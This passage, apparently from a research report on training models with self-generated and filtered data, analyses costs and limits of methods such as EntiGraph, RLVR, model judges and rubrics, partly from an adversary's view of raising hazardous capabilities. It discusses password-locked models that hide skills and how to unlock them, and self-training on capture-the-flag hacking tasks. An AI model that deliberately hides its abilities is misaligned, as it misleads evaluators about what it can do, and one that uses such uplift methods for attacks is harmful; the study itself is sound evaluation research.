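The researchers therefore used a language model to multiply the texts. Their method, EntiGraph, first lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then asks the model to explain how each pair or group of three is related in the document. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After training on them, Llama 3 answered 56.2 per cent of the questions correctly. The original model scored 60.4 per cent when it could look up passages while answering. Training gave 80 per cent of the improvement that looking up passages gave. Plain paraphrases helped much less, and the researchers stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

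According to Yang and colleagues, the method rearranges knowledge without adding any. If one chapter links A to B and another links B to C, a model that trains on the chapters may never connect A with C. The generated text states that connection. In their mathematical model, a library is a network in which each stated relation is a one-way link between two items. With 1,000 items and an average of two outgoing links each, the library contains only 0.2 per cent of the possible relations. By their formula, though, chains of links connect about 64 per cent of all pairs. Enough rewriting could teach the AI model all of these, but no amount could teach it the other 36 per cent.

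GPT-4 wrote the EntiGraph data, so the experiment does not purely test self-generated data. GPT-4 is unlikely to have simply passed on what it remembered, because without the texts it answered only 51.3 per cent of the questions correctly, fewer than the small model did after training. Yang (2026) explains in a later thesis, *Continually self-improving AI*, that the stronger model was a deliberate choice because the aim was to study how much a model can learn from a small library. Zweiger and colleagues provide better evidence that a target model can do its own rewriting, although they worked with much shorter texts and used a reward.

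Documents can also supply the solutions in a training set. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, had a model read texts from the web and write an instruction that each text would answer. The model then selected the best pairs for its own training. After two rounds, their LLaMA model outperformed, on a public leaderboard, every other LLaMA-based model that had not trained on a stronger model's output. People had written the solutions for other reasons, and the researchers paid nothing for them.

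### Model collapse

The main objection to training a model on its own output over and over is model collapse, the gradual decline that can set in when each generation of the model trains on the output of the one before.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts an early result: if a researcher fits a bell curve to some data, draws new samples from it, fits another curve to those samples and keeps repeating the process, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 samples per round and the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the variance falls by 1 per cent per round on average, so 37 per cent is left after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. Rare cases disappear first, because a small sample often contains none of them. An answer that a model gives once in a thousand attempts has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. These random losses accumulate when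 each round starts from the last round's output, even if the average gradient is zero.

This example replaces all the data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original human data. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, some researchers dispute this, arguing that accumulation only delays the decline and that each round may need fresh human data. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examined whether errors grow without limit, while *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than models trained purely on real data. Both can be true, since a model's performance may decline and then level off.

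Collapse is a minor concern for one short fine-tuning run. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that repeated fine-tuning can also cause collapse, even in a model that has already been pretrained. But a single run is only one round, and in the bell-curve example one round removes 1 per cent of the variance. Zhang and colleagues checked for a loss of variety after their single round by counting the problems that a model solved at least once in five attempts. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the share rose from 53.5 to 71.6 per cent. This was a larger gain than for single attempts, so the model had not settled on one way of solving each problem.

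Repeated rounds of voting or likelihood selection are riskier because these methods discard minority answers by design. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up the decline, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which rewards based on majority votes led to collapse during long training. Keeping the original documents and seed demonstrations in every round's training set can reduce the risk.

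### What the expert still has to supply

Unchecked self-generated data can almost completely replace two of the four parts of a demonstration, the tasks and the candidate solutions. The process usually still starts with some human material, such as the 175 examples for Self-Instruct or the 10,000 problem statements that Zhang and colleagues took from an existing collection, but the amount of this material does not limit how much the model can write.

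Voting and sharpening can only partly replace an expert's judgement. They are useful when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, as it may in school mathematics, but nobody can tell from the votes alone whether it does. If the model gives the same answer fifty times, the problem could be easy or the model could have a firm misconception, and someone who knows the right answer has to check which.

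Missing facts have to come from a document or a tool. Rewriting a source can spread facts through the training data only if they are in the source or follow from it. For the warehouse, a copy of the manual would be enough.

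## Keeping only the outputs that pass an automatic check

In fields such as programming and mathematics, a computer can do much of the work of judging whether training data are good. A developer has the target model write many solutions to each task, runs them through a checker, discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model. The checker can be a set of tests for programs, while for mathematics problems it usually compares the final answer with a known one.

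Researchers call a single pass through this cycle rejection sampling and repeated passes expert iteration. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes STaR, a 2022 version that also gives the model a hint on tasks it has failed and lets it try again. The developer leaves the hint out during training, so the hint works like the manual in the warehouse prompt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the filter with a score, typically 1 for a solution that passes and 0 for one that fails. Training on these scores makes passing solutions more likely and failing ones less likely.

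All of these methods push the model in much the same direction. Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a task, and let p be the acceptance rate, which is the sum of P(y) over all answers that pass. Then

∇p = Σ ∇P(y) = Σ P(y) × ∇ log P(y) = p × (average of ∇ log P(y) over accepted answers)

where the sums run over passing answers only. Without a checker, the sum would cover every answer and come to zero, as in the proof by Zhang and colleagues. With a checker, training on accepted answers moves the weights, on average, in the direction that raises the acceptance rate. RLVR follows the same average direction on any single task. Penalising failures does not change that average, but it can make the result depend less on luck when there are only a few attempts. In Li and Liu's formula for reinforcement learning, filtering corresponds to a penalty β close to zero, where only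 passing answers keep any probability.

### What an accepted output costs

With an acceptance rate of p, N attempts produce pN accepted outputs on average, so each accepted output takes an average of 1/p attempts. If the model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, the average is 50 attempts. But there is still a 36 per cent chance that none of those 50 will pass, and a 95 per cent chance of at least one success requires 149 attempts.

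The acceptance rate also limits how much the model can learn from each accepted output. The filter reduces the probability of every failing answer to zero and multiplies the others by 1/p so that they add up to one. An accepted answer that took −log₂ P(y) bits to encode before now takes −log₂(P(y)/p) bits. The saving is the same for every accepted answer:

−log₂ P(y) + log₂(P(y)/p) = log₂(1/p)

If 2 per cent of attempts pass, an accepted answer carries 5.6 bits, however long it is. The warehouse model starts the count at six in one program out of a thousand, so an accepted program takes 1,000 attempts and carries 10 bits. Every further bit doubles the number of attempts, so a model cannot find a large missing fact by guessing. A forty-character access code with 36 possibilities for each character contains 207 bits, and the model would need about 10⁶² guesses to find it. If the checker reported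 on each character separately, 1,440 guesses would be enough.

An average acceptance rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose a model solves one of ten tasks in 20 per cent of its attempts and the other nine in only 0.2 per cent. The average is about 2 per cent, but 50 attempts at each task produce about ten accepted solutions to the easy one and about one across the other nine, so most of the training set covers what the model could already do. Repeating the cycle of sampling, checking and training helps if the skill carries over to the hard tasks. If the first round raises the rate on a hard task from 0.2 to 2 per cent, the next accepted solution takes 50 attempts on average instead of 500.

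### When the checker makes mistakes

These figures assume a perfect checker. For an imperfect one, let c be the share of the model's outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that pass, and f the share of wrong outputs that pass. The share of kept outputs that are correct is then

c × t / (c × t + (1 − c) × f)

Suppose the model writes 10,000 solutions, of which 200 are correct, and the checker passes 95 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It keeps 190 correct solutions and 490 wrong ones, so only 28 per cent of the training set is correct. If the checker instead passes 0.1 per cent of the wrong solutions, about ten get through and 95 per cent of the training set is correct.

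| Correct before filtering | Attempts per accepted output, perfect checker | Bits per accepted output, perfect checker | Correct after filtering, 5% of wrong outputs pass | Correct after filtering, 0.1% of wrong outputs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 | 68% | 99% |
| 2% | 50 | 5.6 | 28% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 2% | 49% |

The table assumes that 95 per cent of correct outputs pass. Losing the other 5 per cent matters little, because the developer can replace them with about 5 per cent more attempts. Accepting wrong outputs does far more damage, especially on hard tasks, where wrong outputs greatly outnumber correct ones. It also makes the acceptance rate misleading. In the example, the lax checker passes 6.8 per cent of outputs and the strict one passes 2 per cent of outputs from the same model.

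Over several rounds, the results depend on whether the checker's errors are random. If the lax checker errs at random each time, and the model learns each filtered set perfectly, the share of correct outputs rises from 2 per cent to 28, then 88, then 99. But a program tends to repeat its mistakes. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the share stays at 28 per cent after the first round, even though every output now passes.

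When Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded a model's programs based on ratings from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, instead of test results, the model improved a little faster at first. Its programs later got worse because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave its highest ratings to incorrect programs.

A check that compares only final answers can also pass solutions with faulty working. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the working behind correct answers to questions that a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. On primary-school arithmetic, they found sound working at least once for 24 of the 25 such questions that the original model had solved. On AIME, a difficult American school competition, they found it for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Few of these questions were solved by luck alone, but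 these counts don't measure how many individual solutions with the right answer had faulty working.

Filtering is useful where checking a solution is easier than producing one, a difference known as the generation–verification gap. One way to measure the gap is to subtract the model's accuracy before filtering from the accuracy of the outputs that pass. In the example, the gap is 26 percentage points for the lax checker and 93 for the strict one. A computer can check a finished sudoku instantly, however long it took to solve. The gap almost disappears for a question like who was treasurer of a village football club in 1931, because anyone who can check the answer already knows it or has the club's records. Where only an expert can judge the output, the cost again includes the expert's time.

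### Recovering a hidden skill

The password-locked models show how well filtering works when a skill is certainly present. Greenblatt and colleagues tested programming, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. The locked models imitated a weak model, which was Pythia-1B, with one billion parameters, for every task except the multiple-choice questions.

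Good demonstrations removed most of these locks quickly, and they also worked outside the subject they covered. Training on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored the skill in the others. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from either subject restored the skill in the other. Someone trying to unlock a skill may therefore not need demonstrations from the most sensitive part of the field.

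Weaker demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. The researchers also trained the locked models on solutions from Llama-7B, which is worse at these tasks than the locked models were with the password. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often well short of their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that they surpassed Llama-7B because they could not fully imitate its errors. They add that this shortfall weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

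On code critiques, even good demonstrations by another author left a gap. The gap closed when the researchers used critiques that the same model had written before they locked it. A model may learn more easily from solutions it could have written itself, which is an advantage of training it on its own outputs that pass the check.

The researchers then tried to unlock the models without any good demonstrations. In expert iteration, the locked model wrote one solution to each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best. They repeated this for 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 solutions. A second method trained the model to prefer the better of two solutions. It ran for twelve rounds, each with two solutions to each of 1,100 problems. Both methods recovered most of the skill in programming and code critiques.

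In mathematics they did much worse. Pythia-1B is so bad at competition problems that a model imitating it almost never produced a correct solution to learn from. In another test, the researchers locked models to output random tokens, and reinforcement learning could not recover the skill in those models either.

The selection rule helps explain why a weak start is such a handicap. In each round, the researchers always kept 64 of the 640 solutions, choosing at random among equally good ones. If at least 10 per cent of the 640 are correct, all 64 can be correct. At 2 per cent, only about 13 are correct, so the other 51 in the training set are wrong. At 0.1 per cent, about half of all rounds contain no correct solution.

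### Why a few seeds can matter

Seed demonstrations can get the process past this point. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned some locked models on a few solutions from the mediocre model Pythia-7B before starting reinforcement learning. This often led to high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The seeds only have to raise the acceptance rate. If it rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the next accepted solution takes 100 attempts instead of 10,000, and the checker can then pick out solutions better than the seeds. Training on the seeds worked best when it stopped earlier than the test scores suggested, perhaps because longer training left less variety for the checker to choose from.

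Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden skills. Their weak behaviour came from a small model trained to imitate good solutions, so the locked models were at least attempting the task in the right way. In two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's solutions also raised the score slightly, so a small part of the recovery may not have depended on good examples. In a toy task, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning.

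Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, provide a later, indirect test of the value of seeds, using ordinary models. They worked with GRPO, a widely used form of RLVR that scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. When the acceptance rate is 2 per cent, all eight fail 85 per cent of the time.

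In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked ten problems that the target model could solve only after dozens of attempts and ten that were just too hard for it to solve in 256 attempts. They had a teacher model write solutions to these 20 problems, fine-tuned the target model on the solutions and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five target models and three sets of mathematics problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary GRPO. Of 538 problems that the original models had failed to solve, 226 became solvable, while the models lost the ability to solve about 38 others.

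This is good evidence that a small number of well-chosen solutions can help where rewards alone do little. However, the method also selected the reinforcement-learning problems by difficulty, so the teacher's solutions may not explain all of the improvement. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO did better than this method on four of the six measures. Some starting scores were also strangely low. One model trained for reasoning got only 15 per cent of MATH500 questions right on its first attempt, which suggests that some of its answers were cut short or in the wrong format. Part of the improvement may have come from fixing those faults.

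### Thirty-three successful runs

Wei and colleagues applied the filter to cybersecurity, a field that risk assessors worry about. They used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, in a set of files or a computer system. A program can compare the submitted string with the right one, so the check is almost never wrong. The target model was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which ran commands and read the results for up to 20 rounds per task.

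The researchers took 90 usable exercises from a competition for high-school students and set 36 aside for testing. The model attempted each of the other 54 once and solved 33. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the records of those 33 runs. They left out STaR's hints to learn what an adversary could achieve without outside knowledge.

The whole procedure took 7.1 hours on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, with 1.68 hours spent collecting the runs, 4.30 training and 1.12 testing. Wei and colleagues had budgeted eight hours, which they price at less than $36. At that rate, collecting the 33 runs cost less than $8, or about 23 cents each, compared with the $600 assumed earlier for an expert's demonstration. The comparison favours the automated method because the competition's organisers had already written the exercises and the flags. The 7.1 hours also exclude any trial runs needed to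 find good training settings.

Before training, the model solved 58 per cent of the test exercises on average in a single attempt. After five passes over the training data, it solved more, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, it improved further on single attempts at the training exercises, but it solved fewer when it had many attempts, because its runs had become too similar.

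The largest improvement the paper reports within the eight-hour budget, more than 40 per cent, came from having the model revise its own instructions after each failure, not from self-training. In eight hours, an untrained model can make up to 33 attempts per exercise, while training leaves time for only about three. Self-training is therefore more useful to an attacker who gets a single try, for example because the target locks him out after a failure.

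The 54 pass-or-fail results contained at most 54 bits of information. The model also learned something from the files and error messages it read, but it must already have had most of the skill. The experiment used only 36 test exercises, all from the same competition as the training data, so it provides little evidence about how far the improvement would carry over to other security work.

### New skills or better odds

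Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models anything new or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. They usually argue about a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with acceptance rate p, the chance is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model might solve each of ten problems 1 per cent of the time. Training might then raise the rate to 90 per cent on seven of them and reduce it to zero on the other three. The average score on a single attempt would rise from 1 to 63 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would solve 92 per cent of the problems and the trained one 70 per cent.

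Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with RLVR did better in one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The original model could already solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. The trained model's solutions were also among the outputs that the original model was more likely to write.

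By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of the original at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas the RLVR methods of the time could not. They tested six RLVR algorithms and found only small differences between them. Raising the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, and they left open whether much more training could change the result. Cai and colleagues cite one reply, *ProRL* (2025), for the claim that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve.

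Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that a model can gain new skills even as its pass@k falls. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, though it can reduce the variety of the model's solutions. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of training problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 per cent. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the data, the average single-attempt score on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

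Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult tests. With no correct solutions to imitate, this training worked only by making the sampled mistakes less likely.

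A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. On three larger tests, the score changed by less than half a point. These results are therefore better evidence that developers can avoid losing skills than that RLVR adds many new ones. Some of the apparent gains from RLVR also come from how the model presents its answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response, the original model's scores improved on every test.

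The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained language model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly improved pass@1. The researchers suspect that the worked solutions had already taught the model what it might otherwise have discovered through reinforcement learning. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the gains would last with more attempts, since some of the models Yue and colleagues tested needed hundreds of attempts to overtake their counterparts trained with reinforcement learning.

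Two other papers support the sceptics. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) largely agrees with Li and Liu that RLVR without outside exploration mainly changes the frequency of solutions the model already produces. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed models' final outputs but not how they internally represent errors in arithmetic.

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it then succeeds after training, researchers may count the problem as newly solvable, although the model could have solved it before training if given more attempts.

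Training also helps an adversary more if he will not have a checker when he uses the model. Without one, he cannot tell which answers are good when only 1 per cent of them are, so raising the success rate to 90 per cent turns a useless model into one that is usually right. If he has a checker and failed attempts do him little harm, 1 per cent may already be enough, and the same training mostly saves computing time.

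## When only an expert can check the outputs

Suppose the frozen-food warehouse also needs a written laboratory protocol for counting the bacteria in a batch of peas. The technician mashes some peas in sterile water, dilutes the mixture tenfold several times, spreads a little of each dilution on a plate of nutrient jelly and counts the colonies that grow over three days. A language model can write fifty versions of this protocol in a few minutes. If 49 of them omit the step of changing the pipette tip between dilutions, a technician who follows one of those will carry bacteria from the stronger mixtures into the weaker ones. The colonies will still look normal, but the count will be too high.

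A test can run the warehouse's temperature program in a second and compare the result with the log sheet. To test a protocol, somebody has to carry it out on peas with a known number of bacteria and wait three days. A bad result might also come from stale jelly or careless work, so each trial needs repeating. At an acceptance rate of 2 per cent, a training set of 1,000 good protocols would take about 50,000 trials. A microbiologist could spot the missing step by reading the protocol, but the model and its user don't have her knowledge.

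Other fields have the same problem. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes testing research plans by experiment as slow and expensive. It adds that accurate simulators are infeasible in medicine and that letting a half-trained model learn by trial and error in the real world would raise ethical concerns.

Even tests designed for laboratory work usually assess only what a model writes. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has 149 tasks based on the differences between published protocols and versions that working scientists had adapted. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2 per cent of the available marks. When only the best of ten attempts at each task counted, it still missed about a quarter of the tasks. Another model marked the answers, and Sivakumar and colleagues point out that the scores don't show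 whether a model's advice would improve results in the laboratory.

### The break-even rule

If an expert has to judge the outputs, filtering replaces her writing time with reading time. Let w be the hours she needs to write one demonstration, c the hours she needs to check one output, and p the acceptance rate. Each accepted output takes 1/p attempts on average, and she has to check all of them, so it costs her c/p hours. Filtering saves expert time only if

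c/p < w, or equivalently p > c/w

Suppose an expert takes two hours to write a demonstration and charges $100 an hour. Writing 1,000 demonstrations takes 2,000 hours and costs $200,000.

With an automatic checker, the expert writes only 50 seed demonstrations, which take 100 hours and cost $10,000. If 2 per cent of the model's outputs pass, the model has to write 50,000 to produce 1,000 good ones. At 5,000 tokens each, the outputs total 250 million tokens, which cost $250 at an assumed price of $1 per million. The total cost is $10,250 plus the cost of building the checker.

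Without the automatic checker, experts have to read all 50,000 outputs. At ten minutes each, the checks alone take about 8,333 hours and cost $833,000, more than four times as much as writing the demonstrations by hand. The break-even acceptance rate is about 8 per cent, which is the ten minutes needed to check an output divided by the 120 minutes needed to write a demonstration.

| How the 1,000 demonstrations are made | Expert hours, including seeds | Total cost |
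|---|---|---|
| Experts write all of them | 2,000 | $200,000 |
| Model writes, program checks, 2% pass | 100 | $10,250 plus the checker |
| Model writes, experts check, 2% pass | 8,433 | about $844,000 |
| Model writes, experts check, 10% pass | 1,767 | about $177,000 |
| Model writes, experts check, 50% pass | 433 | about $43,000 |

Filtering also can't cut the expert's time per demonstration by more than a factor of twelve, because each output takes ten minutes to check even if every one passes. This limit doesn't apply when the checker is automatic.

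The rule assumes that ten minutes are enough to find any error. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) instead treats checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error after t minutes is e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. Suppose each bad output has one serious error and κ is five minutes. After ten minutes, the expert would miss the error in 14 per cent of bad outputs. Since bad outputs outnumber good ones by 49 to one, only about 13 per cent of the outputs she approved would be right.

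If she wants 95 per cent of the approved outputs to be right, she has to search each one for about 34 minutes before approving it. She can stop as soon as she finds an error, so bad outputs take about five minutes each. One accepted demonstration takes 34 + 49 × 5 = 279 minutes, still more than twice the time it takes to write one. Under these assumptions, the break-even acceptance rate is about 5 per cent. If an error takes ten minutes to find on average, the break-even rate rises to about 12 per cent, so filtering is less worthwhile when errors are harder to find, even if the model makes no more of them.

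Real review times can be much longer than ten minutes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. On 220 of the tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version, so the break-even rate is about 27 per cent.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long the work would take if the professional kept asking a model for new versions until one was better than a human expert's. With GPT-4o, whose version was better 12.5 per cent of the time, the work would take more than twice as long as doing it unaided. With o4-mini, at 29.1 per cent, it would go 1.06 times as fast as unaided, and with GPT-5, at 39 per cent, 1.39 times as fast. Newer models should pass more often, but Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speed-up for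 GPT-5 to 3.6 times.

Training data may not have to meet such a high standard. Many of GPT-5's losing entries were acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and a developer might keep those. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are right, but two experts comparing the same work agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

### Model judges

A language model can check an output for a few cents, which would avoid paying for an expert's time. Whether the model is good enough depends on how often it judges a single output correctly, which some of the most encouraging studies don't measure.

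In *LabCompiler* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, experts rescored 30 per cent of the answers that a model judge had marked. Their average scores differed from the judge's by less than two percentage points. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) found that automated scoring ranked seven protocol-writing systems almost exactly as three laboratory scientists did, with a correlation of 0.93. These results are good evidence that a model judge can compare systems. But a filter has to assess each protocol separately, and a judge can get the averages right even if it overrates half of the protocols and underrates the other half.

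Agreement on individual outputs is more mixed. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues had three leading models judge research plans using the same guidelines as human experts, and found a kappa of 0.297 between the models' majority verdict and the experts'. *PRBench* (2025) reports about 0.60 for two of its three model judges on 101 professional tasks, compared with 0.59 between two experts. Its judges had an easier task because they only had to decide whether an answer met each item on a list written by experts. In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's marks on a Polish qualifying exam for the national appeal board differed substantially from the human examiners' marks.

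Suppose a judge and an expert each approve half of a mixed batch. They then agree on 65 per cent of the outputs if kappa is 0.3, and on 80 per cent if it is 0.6. If the judge makes errors at the same rates when only 2 per cent of outputs are good, filtering raises the share of good ones to about 4 per cent in the first case and 7.5 per cent in the second. Even a judge that agrees with an expert as well as another expert does would therefore leave a training set of mostly bad outputs.

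A model judge can still help by filtering outputs before the expert reads them. With the better of these two judges, she would read about 13 outputs for each good one instead of 50. At ten minutes each, this takes 133 minutes, slightly longer than writing a demonstration. With a judge that passes 95 per cent of good outputs and 5 per cent of bad ones, the time falls to 36 minutes. An adversary would struggle to find out which kind of judge he has, because he needs an expert to test it.

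The instructions given to a judge also affect how thoroughly it checks. In an experiment by Lijo, one model reviewed business briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When the prompt put the drafter's error rate at a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

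Experts can also train a judge, which makes their work a fixed cost instead of a cost for every output. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for written mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. They note that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. A model asked to write and assess a proof in one go also tends to declare it correct.

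The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the reason, so the mathematicians also rated its explanations, and the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults it named were real.

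In the last two rounds of training, these models did all the labelling. The system ran the verifier several times on each proof and accepted a low score only if the second model confirmed the faults. Proofs that remained doubtful could be discarded or sent to an expert. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and mathematicians confirmed its proofs. The best human score was 90.

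This is strong evidence that a trained judge can replace much expert checking in mathematics. But a proof contains, in principle, everything needed to judge it. A lab protocol can look correct on paper and still fail because of how a particular enzyme or batch of cells behaves. If experts scored protocols only by reading them, a judge trained on their scores would miss the same failures they do.

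### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of points that a good answer to a particular task must cover. For the pea protocol, it might require a fresh pipette tip for each dilution, two plates per dilution and a note of the room temperature. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give essential points a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. One of their scoring methods is

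score = sum of the weights of the points met / sum of all weights

If the three pea points fall into these three classes, a protocol that omits only the second plate scores 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This version worked better overall.

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B for medical conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the model on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, for which doctors had written the marking criteria.

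| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Model judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Model judge comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

A model that had seen a reference answer could write rubrics about as useful as the human ones. Rubrics it wrote without one still improved on the plain judge by 8 points. The expert answers were much more useful as a basis for marking than as demonstrations to imitate.

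HealthBench itself uses rubrics and a model judge, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well under that kind of grading. The method also improved results on difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 per cent relative to the plain judge. Those questions have fixed answers, so the training did more than teach the model to satisfy a rubric.

Goel and colleagues applied rubrics to research plans, which are closer to laboratory protocols. A model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each. The target model, Qwen3-30B, then wrote plans without seeing the requirements, and a frozen copy of it used them to grade the plans. Having the requirements made grading easier than planning, so the model could learn from a grader no more capable than itself.

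The researchers used human experts only at the end, to check the results in machine learning. Twenty-five experts compared plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison, for a total of 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70 per cent of the time and judged that 84 per cent of the rubric points were necessary for a good plan. At the $100 an hour assumed above, this check would have cost $22,500.

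The specialists rated the trained model's plans as more feasible in only 36 per cent of comparisons, because the plans had become more complicated. The model's own marks kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have raised the weaker judge's marks. The researchers could detect this divergence only because they had a stronger judge for comparison, which the developer of the most capable model would not have.

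In a separate test, training a four-billion-parameter model to imitate model-written reference plans reduced the share of rubric points it met from 12.0 to 3.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning using the model's own grades raised the share to 21.7 per cent, and the best version, which used a larger model as the judge, reached 29.7 per cent. The reference plans were vague and met only 24.1 per cent of the points, so the test is weak evidence of how well demonstrations by a real expert would work. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training drew out planning abilities the model already had, and they leave teaching new ones to future work.

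### Agreement among samples

Majority voting needs neither an expert nor a judge, but it works only if the model's most common answer is usually right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested this on 198 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions, sampling 64 answers per question from each of two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's majority answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time on the questions where its answers agreed most. Llama-3-8B's was right 28.6 per cent of the time on the questions where its own answers agreed most, hardly better than guessing among four options.

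A developer who kept only the answers with the highest agreement would train Qwen on a set in which nearly half the answers were wrong. Voting raised its average accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent, but made it less likely to be right on 56.6 per cent of the questions. The probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter also did not help to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Both models are small and did not use long reasoning, so stronger ones may do better.

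Training on the votes can make this worse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *TRUER* (2026) audited this method on mathematics problems and found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82 per cent of all reward errors in the last part of training.

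*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a reason why the method often works anyway. If a model makes unrelated mistakes across a batch of tasks, their effects on the weights can largely cancel out. The effects would add up if the errors shared a common direction, as when a model leaves out the pipette tip in every dilution protocol.

### Tasks built backwards

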